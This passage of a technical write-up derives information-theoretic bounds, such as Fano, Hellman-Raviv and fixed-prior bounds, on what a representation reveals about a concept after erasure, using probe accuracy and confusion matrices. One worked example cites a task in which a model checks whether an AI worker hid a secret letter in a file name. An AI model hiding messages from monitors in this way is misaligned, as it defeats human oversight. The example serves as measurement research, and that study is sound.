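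For any calibrated probe, averaging the smaller of its two probabilities gives the Bayes error of predicting the concept from the probe's confidence alone. That confidence is computed from R and can't contain more information about the concept than R does, so the average is never below e*. Calibration therefore gives another upper bound on e*, but the calculation needs a lower bound. *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* describes a related approach.

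That 2025 paper trains a model to minimise an upper bound on the Bayes error e*. Better training tightens this bound but leaves the lower bound at zero.

Ushio and colleagues show that an estimate based on corrected confidence scores converges to e* if the original scores rank the inputs in the same order as the true posteriors. The correction uses isotonic regression, which replaces the scores with the non-decreasing sequence of probabilities that best fits the observed labels. The estimate's error shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the cube root of the number of examples. However, a probe that has missed some of the information will usually rank inputs incorrectly, and checking the ranking would require the true posteriors, which the method is meant to replace.

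In a test on 10,000 simulated points from two Gaussian classes with deliberately distorted soft labels, using the distorted values directly greatly overestimated the Bayes error, while isotonic regression brought the estimate close to the value from the exact soft labels. On a two-class version of the image dataset CIFAR-10, the uncorrected estimate exceeded the 0.05% test error of an existing classifier. No classifier's true error can be lower than the Bayes error, so the soft labels had to be wrong for this task, probably because people had assigned them after seeing shrunken images.

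For real datasets, where the Bayes error is unknown, they used a test called FeeBee, which replaces a share ρ of the labels with coin tosses. This changes the Bayes error from e* to ρ/2 + (1−ρ)·e*. If an existing classifier has error E, e* must lie between 0 and E, so the estimate should stay within a known range at every noise level. Averaged over noise levels, estimates calibrated with isotonic regression fell outside that range by 0.01 to 0.31 percentage points on six datasets. With beta calibration, they fell outside it by 8.8 points on the clothing-image dataset Fashion-MNIST.

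FeeBee works well when a very accurate classifier narrows the range. After an erasure, the best available probe might have an error of 45%. Without added noise, any estimate of the Bayes error from 0% to 45% would then pass, and these estimates correspond to upper bounds on the information from 1 bit down to 0.1 bits.

Newer work extends soft-label estimation to other performance measures. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, estimate the lowest possible average of the two classes' error rates and the highest possible AUROC. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) covers errors that are weighted unequally. Both still need information about the posterior, which is unavailable for an erased representation.

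### Noise of known size

An experimenter who controls the source of uncertainty can calculate a lower bound on the Bayes error instead of estimating one. In one task by Dai and colleagues, a model reads a memo and judges whether an AI worker has hidden a secret letter in a file name. The answer is yes half the time. In the hardest setting, the memo only narrows the secret letter to a range of up to eight letters, and the file name sometimes contains a matching letter by accident. The Bayes error is exactly 14.5%. Activations computed from the memo alone can't have a lower Bayes error, so they carry at most 0.71 bits about the answer. The known probabilities also give the conditional entropy, 0.490 bits, which lowers the upper bound to 0.51 bits.

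Adding noise to existing labels doesn't limit the information R carries about the original labels. If we replace 40% of balanced gender labels with coin tosses, the Bayes error for the noisy labels is at least 20%, so R carries at most 0.6 bits about them, but it might still determine the original labels.

A linear projection may not limit the information a representation holds about the original labels, although noise does. Pimentel and colleagues argue that different sentences almost never have identical embeddings, because there are only countably many sentences and a continuum of possible vectors. Similarly, after an edit that removes a few directions, two sentences remain distinct unless they differed only along those directions. If no two sentences did, the edit removes no information in exact arithmetic. To reduce I(C;R), an edit has to merge inputs or add randomness.

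*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) applies a similar idea to training data, raising its Bayes error to limit every model that someone might train on it. For activations, Gaussian noise gives a simple guarantee. First clip the activations so that no two are more than a distance D apart. Then add independent noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Each class becomes a mixture of Gaussians whose centres are at most D apart, and two such mixtures can be no easier to tell apart than two single Gaussians at distance D. For a balanced binary label,

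e* ≥ Φ(−D/(2σ)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The right-hand side is the actual Bayes error in the table of Gaussian classes, with D/σ as the distance between the means. If D is half of σ, no classifier can have an error below 40.1%, and the noisy activations carry at most 0.197 bits about the label.

This bound holds in any number of dimensions and needs no probe, but the noise is severe. In a representation with 768 coordinates, the noise vector has a typical length of about 28σ. That is 55 times the largest distance between any two clipped activations, so the noise would probably destroy much of the other content too. The guarantee also covers only one noisy copy of each activation. Averaging 16 independent copies would reduce the noise to a quarter, lower the guaranteed minimum error to 15.9%, and raise the upper bound on the information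 to 0.683 bits.

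## Concepts with unequal class frequencies

Suppose 90% of inputs have label A and 10% have label B. On 80% of inputs, the representation shows for certain that the label is A. On the other 20%, A and B are equally likely given the representation. The best possible classifier is wrong on half of that 20%, so the Bayes error is 10%, the same as the error from always guessing A. An engineer who compared the best possible probe with the majority baseline would find no difference in error and might wrongly conclude that the erasure had worked.

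But the representation still carries more than half of the label information. The label has h(0.1) = 0.469 bits of entropy, and once R is known, only 20% × 1 = 0.2 bits remain. R therefore carries 0.269 bits. A better probe can't reveal them through its accuracy, because accuracy rises only when R changes the best guess. Here R moves the probability of A from 90% to either 100% or 50%, and A remains a best guess in both cases. (Log-loss does detect these bits, because it scores the probabilities rather than the guess.)

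### How much majority-level accuracy can hide

The example above is the worst case for two labels. If the rarer label has frequency p and the Bayes error is also p, the Hellman–Raviv bound limits the information to h(p) − 2p bits, and a representation like the one in the example reaches this limit.

| Frequency of the rarer label | Label entropy, bits | Most information at majority accuracy, bits | Share of the entropy |
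|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.000 | 0 | 0% |
| 46% | 0.995 | 0.075 | 8% |
| 40% | 0.971 | 0.171 | 18% |
| 20% | 0.722 | 0.322 | 45% |
| 10% | 0.469 | 0.269 | 57% |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.061 | 75% |
| 0.1% | 0.0114 | 0.0094 | 82% |

The problem is small for a gender label with a 54/46 split and serious for a rare concept. As the concept's frequency p falls, the share of the label's information that can be hidden from classification error approaches 100%, although the number of hidden bits shrinks along with the label's entropy.

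With more than two classes, a representation can also carry information about the label without reducing the Bayes error below the majority error. For example, five labels with frequencies 0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02 have 1.444 bits of entropy. A representation could narrow the label to two equally likely options, the most frequent label and one of the others, on 80% of inputs, and identify the most frequent label on the remaining 20%. Its Bayes error would be 40%, the same as the majority error, but it would carry 0.644 bits of information about the label.

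None of this depends on exact ties. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) analyses a rare class that lies entirely inside the range of a common one. For instance, let R be a single number, spread uniformly between 0 and 10 for label A and between 4 and 6 for label B, with the same 90/10 split. Between 4 and 6 there are more A's than B's (18% of all inputs against 10%), so the best guess is A everywhere and the Bayes error is exactly 10%. R still carries 0.206 bits about the label, because a value outside 4 to 6 rules out B.

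Hu also proves that for two classes with one-dimensional Gaussian distributions, the MAP rule misclassifies the entire rare class in the limit as its frequency goes to zero. The table shows how quickly this happens when the two means are two standard deviations apart.

| Frequency of B | Majority error | Bayes error | Share of B that the MAP rule recognises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 15.9% | 84.1% |
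| 10% | 10% | 7.0% | 46.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.95% | 9.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.0997% | 0.7% |

Every row uses the same two Gaussians; only the class frequencies change. At 1%, the best classifier makes about 19 errors on 2,000 test items and the constant guess makes about 20, a difference too small to detect in any realistic test.

### Reweighting to equal frequencies

Giving each class the same total weight, without changing the distribution of R within each class, makes the difference visible. In the opening example, eight ninths of the A inputs reveal their label and one ninth are ambiguous, while all the B inputs are ambiguous. With equal weights, ambiguous A inputs make up 5.6% of the total weight and ambiguous B inputs make up 50%, so the best guess for the ambiguous group changes to B. The accuracy is now 94.4%, and R carries 0.739 of the label's 1 bit.

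This accuracy is the balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class. Here it is (8/9 + 1)/2 = 94.4%, and in the 99/1 version of the example it is 99.5%.

Whether R carries any information at all does not depend on the class frequencies. C and R are independent exactly when R has the same distribution within every class, and the frequencies don't appear in that condition. If the mutual information is zero for one set of frequencies, none of them zero, it is zero for every set. The number of bits is different. It measures how far R reduces the uncertainty about the label, and both the initial uncertainty and the reduction depend on how common each label is. Here is the representation from the opening example at four frequencies of B:

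| Frequency of B | Label entropy, bits | Majority accuracy | Best accuracy | Information, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.081 | 99% | 99% | 0.031 |
| 10% | 0.469 | 90% | 90% | 0.269 |
| 50% | 1.000 | 50% | 94.4% | 0.739 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 90% | 98.9% | 0.382 |

When classes are unequal, a representation can hold information about a concept even if no classifier beats always guessing the majority class. Weighting the classes equally removes this problem. With M balanced classes, a Bayes error at the chance level of 1 − 1/M proves that the representation and the concept are independent, as an earlier section showed, and they are then independent at the natural frequencies too. But a failed probe doesn't show that the Bayes error is at chance, because a better classifier might succeed.

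The two amounts of information also limit each other. With the distribution of R within each class held fixed, mutual information is a concave function of the class frequencies. If the rarest class has frequency p_min, the natural frequencies are a mixture of equal frequencies, with weight M·p_min, and some other set. Concavity then gives

I(natural) ≥ M·p_min·I(balanced).

The same argument in reverse gives I(natural) ≤ M·p_max·I(balanced), where p_max is the frequency of the most common class. In the opening example, the ordinary accuracy of 90% gives no positive lower bound on the information. The balanced accuracy of 94.4% guarantees at least 1 − h(0.0556) = 0.690 bits at equal frequencies, and therefore at least 0.2 × 0.690 = 0.138 bits at 90/10.

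### Reporting both numbers

A report on an imbalanced concept should give the class frequencies, the label entropy, and a bound for both the natural and the balanced population. The natural bound describes how much an input reveals on average. It should be compared with the label entropy, since 0.06 bits is three quarters of the information in a label with only 0.08 bits of entropy. The balanced bound describes how well R separates the classes, which matters if an adversary will use the representations on a population where the concept is more common.

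Each bound needs its own error rate and its own entropy. For example, a constant guess on a label with a 99/1 class split is 99% accurate. Using log2 2 = 1 bit as the label's entropy in the Fano bound, instead of the actual 0.081 bits, gives 0.919 bits when the true value is zero.

The probe should also suit the population it is evaluated on. A probe trained on the natural frequencies will often predict the majority class for nearly every example, which gives a balanced accuracy close to chance even when the classes are easy to separate. Weighting the training examples or choosing the decision threshold on validation data avoids this.

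A threshold that suits balanced data can have low overall accuracy on natural data. In the Gaussian example with a 1% rare class, placing the threshold halfway between the means gives 84.1% accuracy on each class and overall, about 15 points worse than always guessing the common class, A. Yet the predictions carry 0.016 bits of information about the class, calculated from the two class accuracies and the class frequencies. By the Fano bound, the MAP rule's 99.05% accuracy guarantees only 0.003 bits.

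Rare classes make the balanced error harder to measure. Suppose a probe correctly classifies all 2,000 test items, of which 20 are from the rare class. If we divide the 5% risk equally between the two classes, the Clopper–Pearson upper limits on the error rate are 16.8% for the rare class and 0.19% for the common one. The balanced error could then be as high as 8.5%, so we can guarantee only 0.58 bits at equal frequencies. With a perfect score on 2,000 randomly drawn balanced items, we could guarantee 0.98 bits. Collecting more examples of the rare class raises the guarantee far more than collecting more of both classes.

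### The fixed-prior Fano bound

With more than two classes, unequal frequencies also weaken the ordinary Fano bound. The bound is sharp only if all the other labels are equally likely whenever the probe is wrong, and rare labels don't occur often enough for that. With the five labels above and an error of 20%, each of the four labels the probe didn't guess would need a posterior probability of 5% on every input. The rarest label would then have a frequency of at least 5%, but its frequency is 2%.

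Ho and Verdú found the largest conditional entropy that is possible for a given error rate and given class frequencies, which information theorists call the prior. Sakai (2020), in *Generalizations of Fano's Inequality for Conditional Information Measures via Majorization Theory*, extends this result to classifiers that name several candidate labels. With one candidate, Sakai's construction reduces to a short algorithm:

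1. Sort the class frequencies from largest to smallest, p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ … ≥ p_M.
2. Raise the first one to 1 − e. The rest must give up 1 − e − p₁ in total.
3. Take this amount from the largest of the rest. Lower p₂ to the level of p₃, then lower both together to the level of p₄, and so on until nothing more has to go.
4. Calculate the entropy of the resulting distribution and subtract it from H(C).

The result is the lower bound on I(C;R). In code, step 3 needs the last position K that the levelling affects. For each candidate K, the common level would be

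w = (p₁ + … + p_K − (1 − e))/(K − 1),

and the right K is the largest one for which w is below p_K. The algorithm applies to errors up to the majority error, 1 − p₁. Above that, the bound is zero.

For the five-label example at 20% error, the first frequency rises from 0.6 to 0.8, so the others must fall by a total of 0.2. The whole reduction comes from the second label, whose frequency falls from 0.3 to 0.1 and is still above the third label's 0.05. The new distribution, (0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02), has an entropy of 1.070 bits, so the bound is 1.444 − 1.070 = 0.374 bits. The ordinary Fano bound is 0.322 bits.

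| Error | Distribution after levelling | Fixed-prior bound, bits | Fano bound, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95, then 0.0125 four times | 1.058 | 1.058 |
| 10% | 0.9, then 0.0267 three times, 0.02 | 0.776 | 0.775 |
| 20% | 0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.374 | 0.322 |
| 30% | 0.7, 0.2, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.139 | −0.037 |
| 40% | 0.6, 0.3, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0 | −0.327 |

The levelling reaches every label and the two bounds agree whenever e is at most M − 1 times the smallest frequency, which is 8% here. With two labels, or with any number of balanced ones, this condition holds for every error up to the majority error, so the fixed-prior bound is no improvement. It is useful for concepts with several classes of very different sizes, when the probe is only moderately accurate.

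At the majority error, step 2 changes nothing, so the final distribution is the prior and the bound is zero. Below the majority error, the algorithm moves some probability from less likely labels to the most likely one. This lowers the entropy, so the bound is positive. Therefore, if a probe's true error is below the majority error, R must carry some information about the concept. The relative-entropy bound from an earlier section, which compares the probe with the majority baseline, is also positive below the majority error but is much weaker. At 30% error, it gives 0.031 bits instead of 0.139.

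#### Why the algorithm works

For each value of R, sorting the posterior probabilities of C from largest to smallest doesn't change their entropy. Entropy is concave, so the average of the sorted posteriors over R has entropy at least as large as their average entropy, H(C|R).

The first entry of the averaged distribution is the accuracy of the MAP rule, 1 − e*. For every k, the distribution's first k entries sum to at least p₁ + … + p_k, because at each value of R the k most probable labels are together at least as probable as the k labels that are most frequent overall.

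Among the distributions with these two properties, the algorithm produces the most even one, which has the highest entropy. H(C|R) therefore can't exceed the entropy from step 4. A trained probe's error may be above e*, but a larger error only makes the final distribution more even, so the lower bound on information stays valid. For the same reason, an upper confidence limit can replace e.

The bound is also the best possible for the given frequencies. At 20% error, a representation R with two values attains it. On 71.4% of inputs the posterior is (0.8, 0.1, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02), and on the other 28.6% the first two probabilities are swapped. These posteriors average to the original prior, the error is 20%, and R carries exactly 0.374 bits about the concept. R helps distinguish the two common labels but gives no information about the three rare ones.

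Sakai points out that Erokhin had already derived the same formula in data compression, where it gives the fewest bits needed to describe a label so that a receiver can reconstruct it with error at most e. A probe with error e reconstructs the label from the representation, so the representation must hold at least that many bits about the label.

#### Probes that never predict the rare classes

On imbalanced data, many probes never output the rarest labels. Ho and Verdú give a tighter version of the bound for this case. Sakai states it in a form that is easy to add to the algorithm, in which the levelling stops at position m if the probe uses only m different outputs.

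Suppose a probe for the five-label concept outputs only the two common labels and has an error of 10%. These labels cover 90% of inputs, so the probe must classify all of those inputs correctly and miss all the rare ones. The levelling can now affect only the second label, whose probability falls to zero. The resulting distribution is (0.9, 0, 0.05, 0.03, 0.02), and the bound rises from 0.776 to 0.826 bits.

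### A small gain over the majority baseline

If a classifier only matches the error of always guessing the majority class, the bound is zero. A small improvement on that error can guarantee much more information when the classes are unequal than when they are balanced. For a 90/10 label, 91% accuracy guarantees h(0.1) − h(0.09) = 0.033 bits, about a hundred times the 0.0003 bits that 51% accuracy guarantees for a balanced label.

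This is because accuracy improves only if R makes another class more likely than the majority class on some inputs. With balanced labels, a tiny shift in probability is enough. With a 90/10 label, R has to raise the probability of B from 10% to more than 50%, which takes strong evidence. More generally, if p₁ and p₂ are the two largest frequencies, each percentage point just above the majority accuracy adds about log2(p₁/p₂)/100 bits to the bound, or 0.032 bits for the 90/10 label. The bound initially grows with the square of the advantage only when the two largest frequencies are equal, as with balanced binary labels.

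The uncertainty in the frequencies matters correspondingly more. If the true split were 91/9, a probe with 91% accuracy would guarantee nothing.

### Misses and false alarms

For binary labels, a probe can have the same error rate with mostly misses (labeling B inputs as A) or mostly false alarms (labeling A inputs as B). Hu and Xing (2012), in *Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications*, derive the least and most information the predictions can carry when the class frequencies are known, and identify which mistakes produce each extreme.

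When one class is much more common than the other, two probes with the same accuracy can carry different amounts of information about the concept. In the opening example, one probe always guesses A, and another guesses B on all the ambiguous inputs. Both are wrong on 10% of inputs. The first misses every B, and its predictions carry no information. The second identifies every B but mislabels an equal number of As, and its predictions carry the full 0.269 bits. Their balanced accuracies are 50% and 94.4%.

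If p is the frequency of the rarer label, the most informative predictions at a given error e never miss it. All their mistakes are false alarms, so the predictions of B are right with probability p/(p+e) and the predictions of A are always right. This gives

I(C;Ĉ) ≤ h(p) − (p+e)·h(e/(p+e)).

At the other extreme, the predictions carry only the h(p) − h(e) bits of the Fano bound. This requires both predictions to be equally reliable, which for a rare label means that most mistakes are misses. With a 90/10 label and 5% error, the least informative probe misses 47% of the B inputs and has very few false alarms. Its predictions carry 0.183 bits, and its balanced accuracy is 76%. The most informative probe has only false alarms. Its predictions carry 0.331 bits, and its balanced accuracy is 97%.

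Hu and Xing treat Bayes and non-Bayes errors separately, because a Bayes error can never exceed p, whereas a trained probe can have any error up to 100%. This is what the two kinds of error allow for a 90/10 label:

| Error | Least information in the predictions, bits | Most information in the predictions, bits | Possible as a Bayes error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.328 | 0.391 | Yes |
| 5% | 0.183 | 0.331 | Yes |
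| 10% | 0 | 0.269 | Yes |
| 20% | 0 | 0.194 | No |
| 30% | 0 | 0.144 | No |

A probe that is wrong twice as often as the majority guess can thus carry 0.194 bits, 41% of the label's entropy, if it labels every B input correctly and mislabels two A inputs as B for each one. An error rate between p and 1 − p is never enough to prove that a probe's predictions carry information, since a probe that ignores R can reach any such rate by guessing B at random on some fraction of inputs. The accuracies on the two classes are enough to tell. The predictions carry information if the share of A inputs that the probe labels B differs from the share of B inputs that it labels B.

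Above 1 − p, the lower bound becomes positive again, since it is the same at e and 1 − e.

The representation can hold more information than the table allows for the predictions, up to 0.369 bits at a Bayes error of 5%. For a binary label, knowing which kinds of mistakes occur doesn't lower this limit. Hledík and colleagues prove that twice the Bayes error remains the tightest possible lower bound on H(C|R) even given the full table of true labels and MAP guesses.

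## Concepts with many classes and the use of the confusion matrix

With two balanced labels and a Bayes error of 20%, the Fano and Hellman–Raviv bounds leave a range of 0.32 bits for I(C;R). With 28 balanced professions and the same Bayes error, the range is four times as wide.

| Balanced classes | Label entropy, bits | Least information, bits | Most information, bits | Gap, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
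| 2 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 3.32 | 1.97 | 2.92 | 0.96 |
| 28 | 4.81 | 3.13 | 4.41 | 1.27 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 4.60 | 6.24 | 1.65 |
| 1,000 | 9.97 | 7.25 | 9.57 | 2.31 |

For errors up to one half, the gap is h(e*) + e*·log2(M−1) − 2e*. Each doubling of the number of classes therefore adds about e* bits, which is 0.2 here. The gap shrinks slightly as a share of the label's entropy, from 32% to 23%.

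The relative uncertainty is much greater at the low accuracies that follow an erasure. If the best possible accuracy on 28 balanced professions is 10%, R carries between 0.06 and 1.49 bits. A representation reaches the upper figure if it narrows every input down to ten equally likely professions.

Only the lower edge depends on the number of wrong labels, because the Fano bound allows for mistakes spread evenly over all of them. Real mistakes usually fall on a few similar labels. A probe that misclassifies a surgeon is more likely to answer "physician" than "poet". For example, a probe for 28 balanced professions might be wrong 20% of the time. If the true label in those cases is always one of three similar professions, each equally likely, the probe's predictions carry 3.77 bits, compared with the Fano bound of 3.13.

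### Information from the confusion matrix

The remedy for the lower bound is to compute I(C;Ĉ) directly. Let n_ij be the number of test items with true label i and predicted label j, let n_i and n_j be the row and column totals, and let n be the number of items. Then

I(C;Ĉ) = Σ (n_ij/n)·log2(n·n_ij/(n_i·n_j)),

where empty cells contribute zero. Here is an invented table for four professions:

| True label | Predicted physician | Predicted nurse | Predicted painter | Predicted photographer |
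|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 80 | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Nurse | 18 | 80 | 1 | 1 |
| Painter | 1 | 1 | 80 | 18 |
| Photographer | 1 | 1 | 18 | 80 |

The accuracy is 80%, which gives a Fano bound of 0.961 bits. The full confusion matrix gives 1.164 bits. Every prediction is equally reliable, so the extra 0.203 bits come entirely from the pattern of mistakes. They are the confusion term in the earlier decomposition of the Fano bound's slack.

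The most accurate probe may not have the most informative confusion matrix. Cepeda-Humerez, Ruess and Tkačik (2019), in *Estimating information in time-varying signals*, point out that a less accurate decoder can have a higher I(C;Ĉ) than even the MAP rule. The probes for the 90/10 label in the previous section came close to an example: they had equal error rates, but one carried 0.269 bits and the other none. A researcher who wants the best lower bound should therefore choose between probes by their I(C;Ĉ) on validation data.

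The method comes from neuroscience, where decoders are used instead of directly estimating the information in neural responses. Zheng and Benjamini (2016), in *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error*, credit Treves with first proposing it in 1997. *Population coding strategies in human tactile afferents*, a study of touch neurons, divides the information in the confusion matrix by the entropy of the stimulus set. It notes that this information, unlike the share of correct answers, reflects how errors are distributed.

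Dividing by the entropy also makes concepts with different numbers of classes easier to compare. In the four-profession table, the predictions carry 58% of the label's 2 bits. Zheng and Benjamini mention a score used in brain-imaging research, (accuracy − chance) / chance, and say they know of no theoretical justification for it. At 80% accuracy, this score is 0.6 for two classes and 21.4 for 28 classes.

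Cepeda-Humerez and colleagues tested decoders on simulated chemical signalling in cells, where they could calculate the true information. In one simulation, two equally likely inputs produced responses with the same average that differed only in how quickly they fluctuated. The responses contained more than 0.9 bits of information about the input, out of a possible 1 bit, but a linear decoder extracted none of it. A decoder that modelled how measurements at different times vary together did best. A widely used nearest-neighbour estimator, which needs no decoder, returned negative values.

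If the tested classes are only a sample of the concept's values, such as 20 cities out of thousands, the estimate from the confusion matrix has the same cap as the Fano bound, here log2 20 = 4.32 bits. Zheng and Benjamini propose an estimator without this cap. In their simulation with 20 classes, its estimates stayed close to the true information even when that was well above the cap. The estimator requires a high-dimensional problem and classes drawn at random from the full set. It can overestimate the information, so it is not a lower bound.

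### Upward bias in small samples

Mutual information computed from a confusion matrix with a finite number of samples is too high on average. *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience* explains that this happens because mutual information cannot be negative, so if the true value is zero, random variation in the counts can only raise the estimate.

For a useless probe that outputs all M labels, the average excess is roughly

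(M−1)²/(2n·ln 2) bits.

With 2,000 test items, the approximate excess is 0.0004 bits for two classes, 0.03 for ten and 0.26 for 28. The approximation requires several items per cell of the confusion matrix. With 28 classes there are fewer than three per cell on average, and the actual excess is closer to 0.3 bits. With 1,000 balanced classes and two test items from each, a probe that guesses uniformly at random would appear to carry about 8.6 of the label's 9.97 bits.

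*Inhibition does not affect the timing code for vocalizations*, a study of the mouse auditory system, estimated information from artificial responses generated independently of the stimuli. The estimate rose with the number of response classes, although the true value was always zero.

The Panzeri–Treves correction calculates the expected excess and subtracts it. The excess depends on how many cells can ever be filled, which may be fewer than the table contains. If each of the 28 professions can receive only four different predictions, the excess on 2,000 items is about 0.02 bits. The number of cells that can be filled is hard to determine because the table does not show whether an empty cell is impossible or merely rare.

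Another correction shuffles the true labels among the test items, recomputes the information and subtracts the average over repeated shuffles. *Rapid and long-lasting improvements in neural discrimination of acoustic signals* used five shuffles for a decoder with eight possible sounds. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* used 100, and found that the correction matters most when the true information is low and makes the estimate slightly too low when the true information is high. One reason for this underestimate is that shuffling fills cells that an informative probe leaves empty. The two corrections can also be combined. *Morphological Neural Computation Restores Discrimination of Naturalistic Textures in Trans-radial Amputees* applied the Panzeri–Treves correction to a table of six textures and then subtracted the average of 200 bootstrap repetitions.

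### A lower bound with confidence limits

A corrected estimate can still lie above the true value. To get a lower bound that holds with 95% confidence, one can reduce the table to three outcomes. Using validation data, write down for each predicted label the K labels that it most often replaces by mistake. Then count three shares on the test set: a, where the prediction is right; b, where it is wrong and the true label is on the list; and c, where it is wrong and the true label is not on the list. Replacing the error indicator in the proof of Fano's inequality with this three-valued outcome gives

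H(C|Ĉ) ≤ H(a,b,c) + b·log2 K + c·log2(M−1−K),

where H(a,b,c) is the entropy of the three shares.

Suppose a probe for 28 balanced professions classifies 1,600 of 2,000 test items correctly. The lists, with three labels each, together cover 360 of the 400 mistakes and leave out 40. The measured shares give a lower bound of 3.61 bits. To get a bound with 95% confidence, the 5% risk is split equally between the total error rate and the share of test items with mistakes outside the lists. The Clopper–Pearson upper limits are then about 21.8% and 2.7%, which reduce the bound to 3.5 bits. The ordinary Fano bound, with the whole 5% risk assigned to the total error rate, is 3.03 bits.

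Using the upper limits is safe here because the predicted label is more likely than any label on its list, and each label on the list is more likely than any label off it. Moving probability from more likely labels to less likely ones makes the distribution more even, which raises the right-hand side. The lists must come from validation data, since lists chosen on the test set would fit chance patterns in that set.

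### An upper bound from the confusion matrix

The full table can also tighten the upper bound, if its predictions come from the MAP rule. Hledík and colleagues apply the Kovalevsky bound separately to each predicted label and average the results. Let e_j be the share of mistakes among the inputs with prediction j, and let φ(e) be the Kovalevsky minimum for the conditional entropy at error e. Then

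I(C;R) ≤ H(C) − Σ P(Ĉ=j)·φ(e_j).

The proof groups the inputs into populations by their MAP prediction. H(C|R) is the average of the conditional entropies in these populations, weighted by their size. The MAP rule still makes the fewest possible mistakes within each population, so e_j is that population's Bayes error and the Kovalevsky bound applies to it.

Because φ is convex, averaging it over the predicted labels gives a value at least as large as applying it to the overall error. The two values are equal if no e_j exceeds one half, since φ(e) = 2e in that range. The confusion matrix therefore improves the bound only when at least one predicted label is wrong more often than right, which requires at least three classes.

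Hledík and colleagues illustrate the bound with five balanced classes:

| True label | Predicted 1 | Predicted 2 | Predicted 3 | Predicted 4 | Predicted 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

The overall error of 40% only places the information between 0.551 and 1.522 bits. The confusion matrix gives a narrower range. Predictions 1 to 4 are never wrong, while prediction 5, made on 60% of inputs, is wrong two thirds of the time. At an error of 2/3 the Kovalevsky minimum is log2 3 = 1.585 bits, so the remaining uncertainty is at least 0.6 × 1.585 = 0.951 bits. The label has 2.322 bits of entropy, which leaves at most 1.371 bits of information. The lower bound is the table's I(C;Ĉ), 0.971 bits, so the width of the range shrinks from 0.97 to 0.40 bits.

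Both ends of the range are attainable. At the lower end, R holds no information about the label beyond the prediction. At the upper end, every input with prediction 5 has three equally likely labels, 5 and two of the others. The advantage of using the full confusion matrix instead of the overall error grows with the number of classes. For a confusion matrix of the same form with 19 classes, the overall error leaves a range 2.03 bits wide, and the full matrix leaves one 0.47 bits wide.

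A trained probe's confusion matrix does not give a valid upper bound on the information R carries about the label. Suppose R determines the label completely, but a badly trained probe predicts class 5 for half of the inputs from each of the other four classes. Its confusion matrix is the same as the one above, so the formula gives 1.371 bits, although R carries all 2.322 bits of information about the label.

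In a confusion matrix produced by the MAP rule, each predicted label must be the most frequent true label among the examples that receive it, so the diagonal entry must be the largest in its column. A matrix that fails this check did not come from the MAP rule, but one that passes may not have either, as the badly trained probe shows. Cepeda-Humerez and colleagues could use the upper bound because they knew the equations that generated their data and could compute the MAP predictions. Hledík and colleagues leave extending the bound to other decoders as an open problem.

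### Fano's inequality for top-k predictions

A probe that ranks all the labels contains more information than its first guess. Its top-k error, written e_k, is the share of inputs whose true label is not among its k highest-ranked labels. Sason and Verdú state the version of Fano's inequality for such lists, which can be written as

H(C|R) ≤ h(e_k) + (1−e_k)·log2 k + e_k·log2(M−k).

The bound for top-k error follows from the two questions used earlier to explain Fano's inequality. The first is whether the true label is on the probe's list of k labels. The second is which label it is, among the k on the list or the M−k off it. For balanced classes, the lower bound on information is D(e_k‖1−k/M), the relative entropy between the probe's top-k error, e_k, and the error of a random list, 1−k/M. If e_k is no lower than 1−k/M, the bound to report is zero.

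If a probe classifies 28 balanced professions with 50% top-1 accuracy and 90% top-5 accuracy, the ordinary Fano bound is 1.43 bits. Given the top-5 list, the remaining uncertainty about the profession is at most 0.469 + 0.9 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 4.524 = 3.011 bits, so the representation carries at least 1.80 bits. If the top-5 accuracy were only 60%, the top-5 bound would be only 0.63 bits, which is weaker than the top-1 bound.

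Combining the top-1 and top-5 accuracies gives a bound of 2.19 bits, which is tighter than either gives alone. The first guess is right on 50% of inputs, one of the next four is right on 40%, and none of the five is right on 10%. These are the same three outcomes as in the confidence method above, except that the list now comes from the probe's ranking of the classes for each input instead of a fixed table.

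The top-k inequality is sharp only if the labels on the list are all equally likely to be true and the labels off the list are also equally likely to be true. This may be impossible when class frequencies are unequal. Sakai extends the fixed-prior bound to lists. The first k frequencies must now add up to 1 − e_k, so the algorithm raises the smallest of them first and takes the same amount from the largest of the rest. For the five-label concept in the previous section and a top-2 error of 4%, the extended bound is 0.222 bits, compared with 0.178 bits from the ordinary top-2 inequality.

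### Second and later posterior probabilities

At each value of R, the Bayes error depends only on the largest posterior probability. Prasad (2014), in *Bayesian Error Based Sequences of Mutual Information Bounds*, tightens the upper and lower bounds on mutual information by adding the second largest, then the third, and so on.

For the upper bound on information, let e₂* be the lowest possible top-2 error, which is one minus the average sum of the two largest posteriors. If the second guess would correct at least half of the first guess's mistakes, Prasad's piecewise linear bound reduces to

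H(C|R) ≥ 2e* + 0.755·e₂*,

where 0.755 is 3·log2 3 − 4. The first term is the Hellman–Raviv minimum. The second accounts for inputs with more than two candidates, which leave more uncertainty than a coin toss.

The matching refinement of Fano's inequality is the three-outcome bound with the second guess as the only label on the list. Suppose that, for 28 balanced professions, the best first guess is wrong on 20% of inputs and the best two guesses are both wrong on 8%. The information then lies between 3.52 and 4.35 bits. This range is 0.83 bits wide, compared with 1.27 bits when only the first guess's error rate is used.

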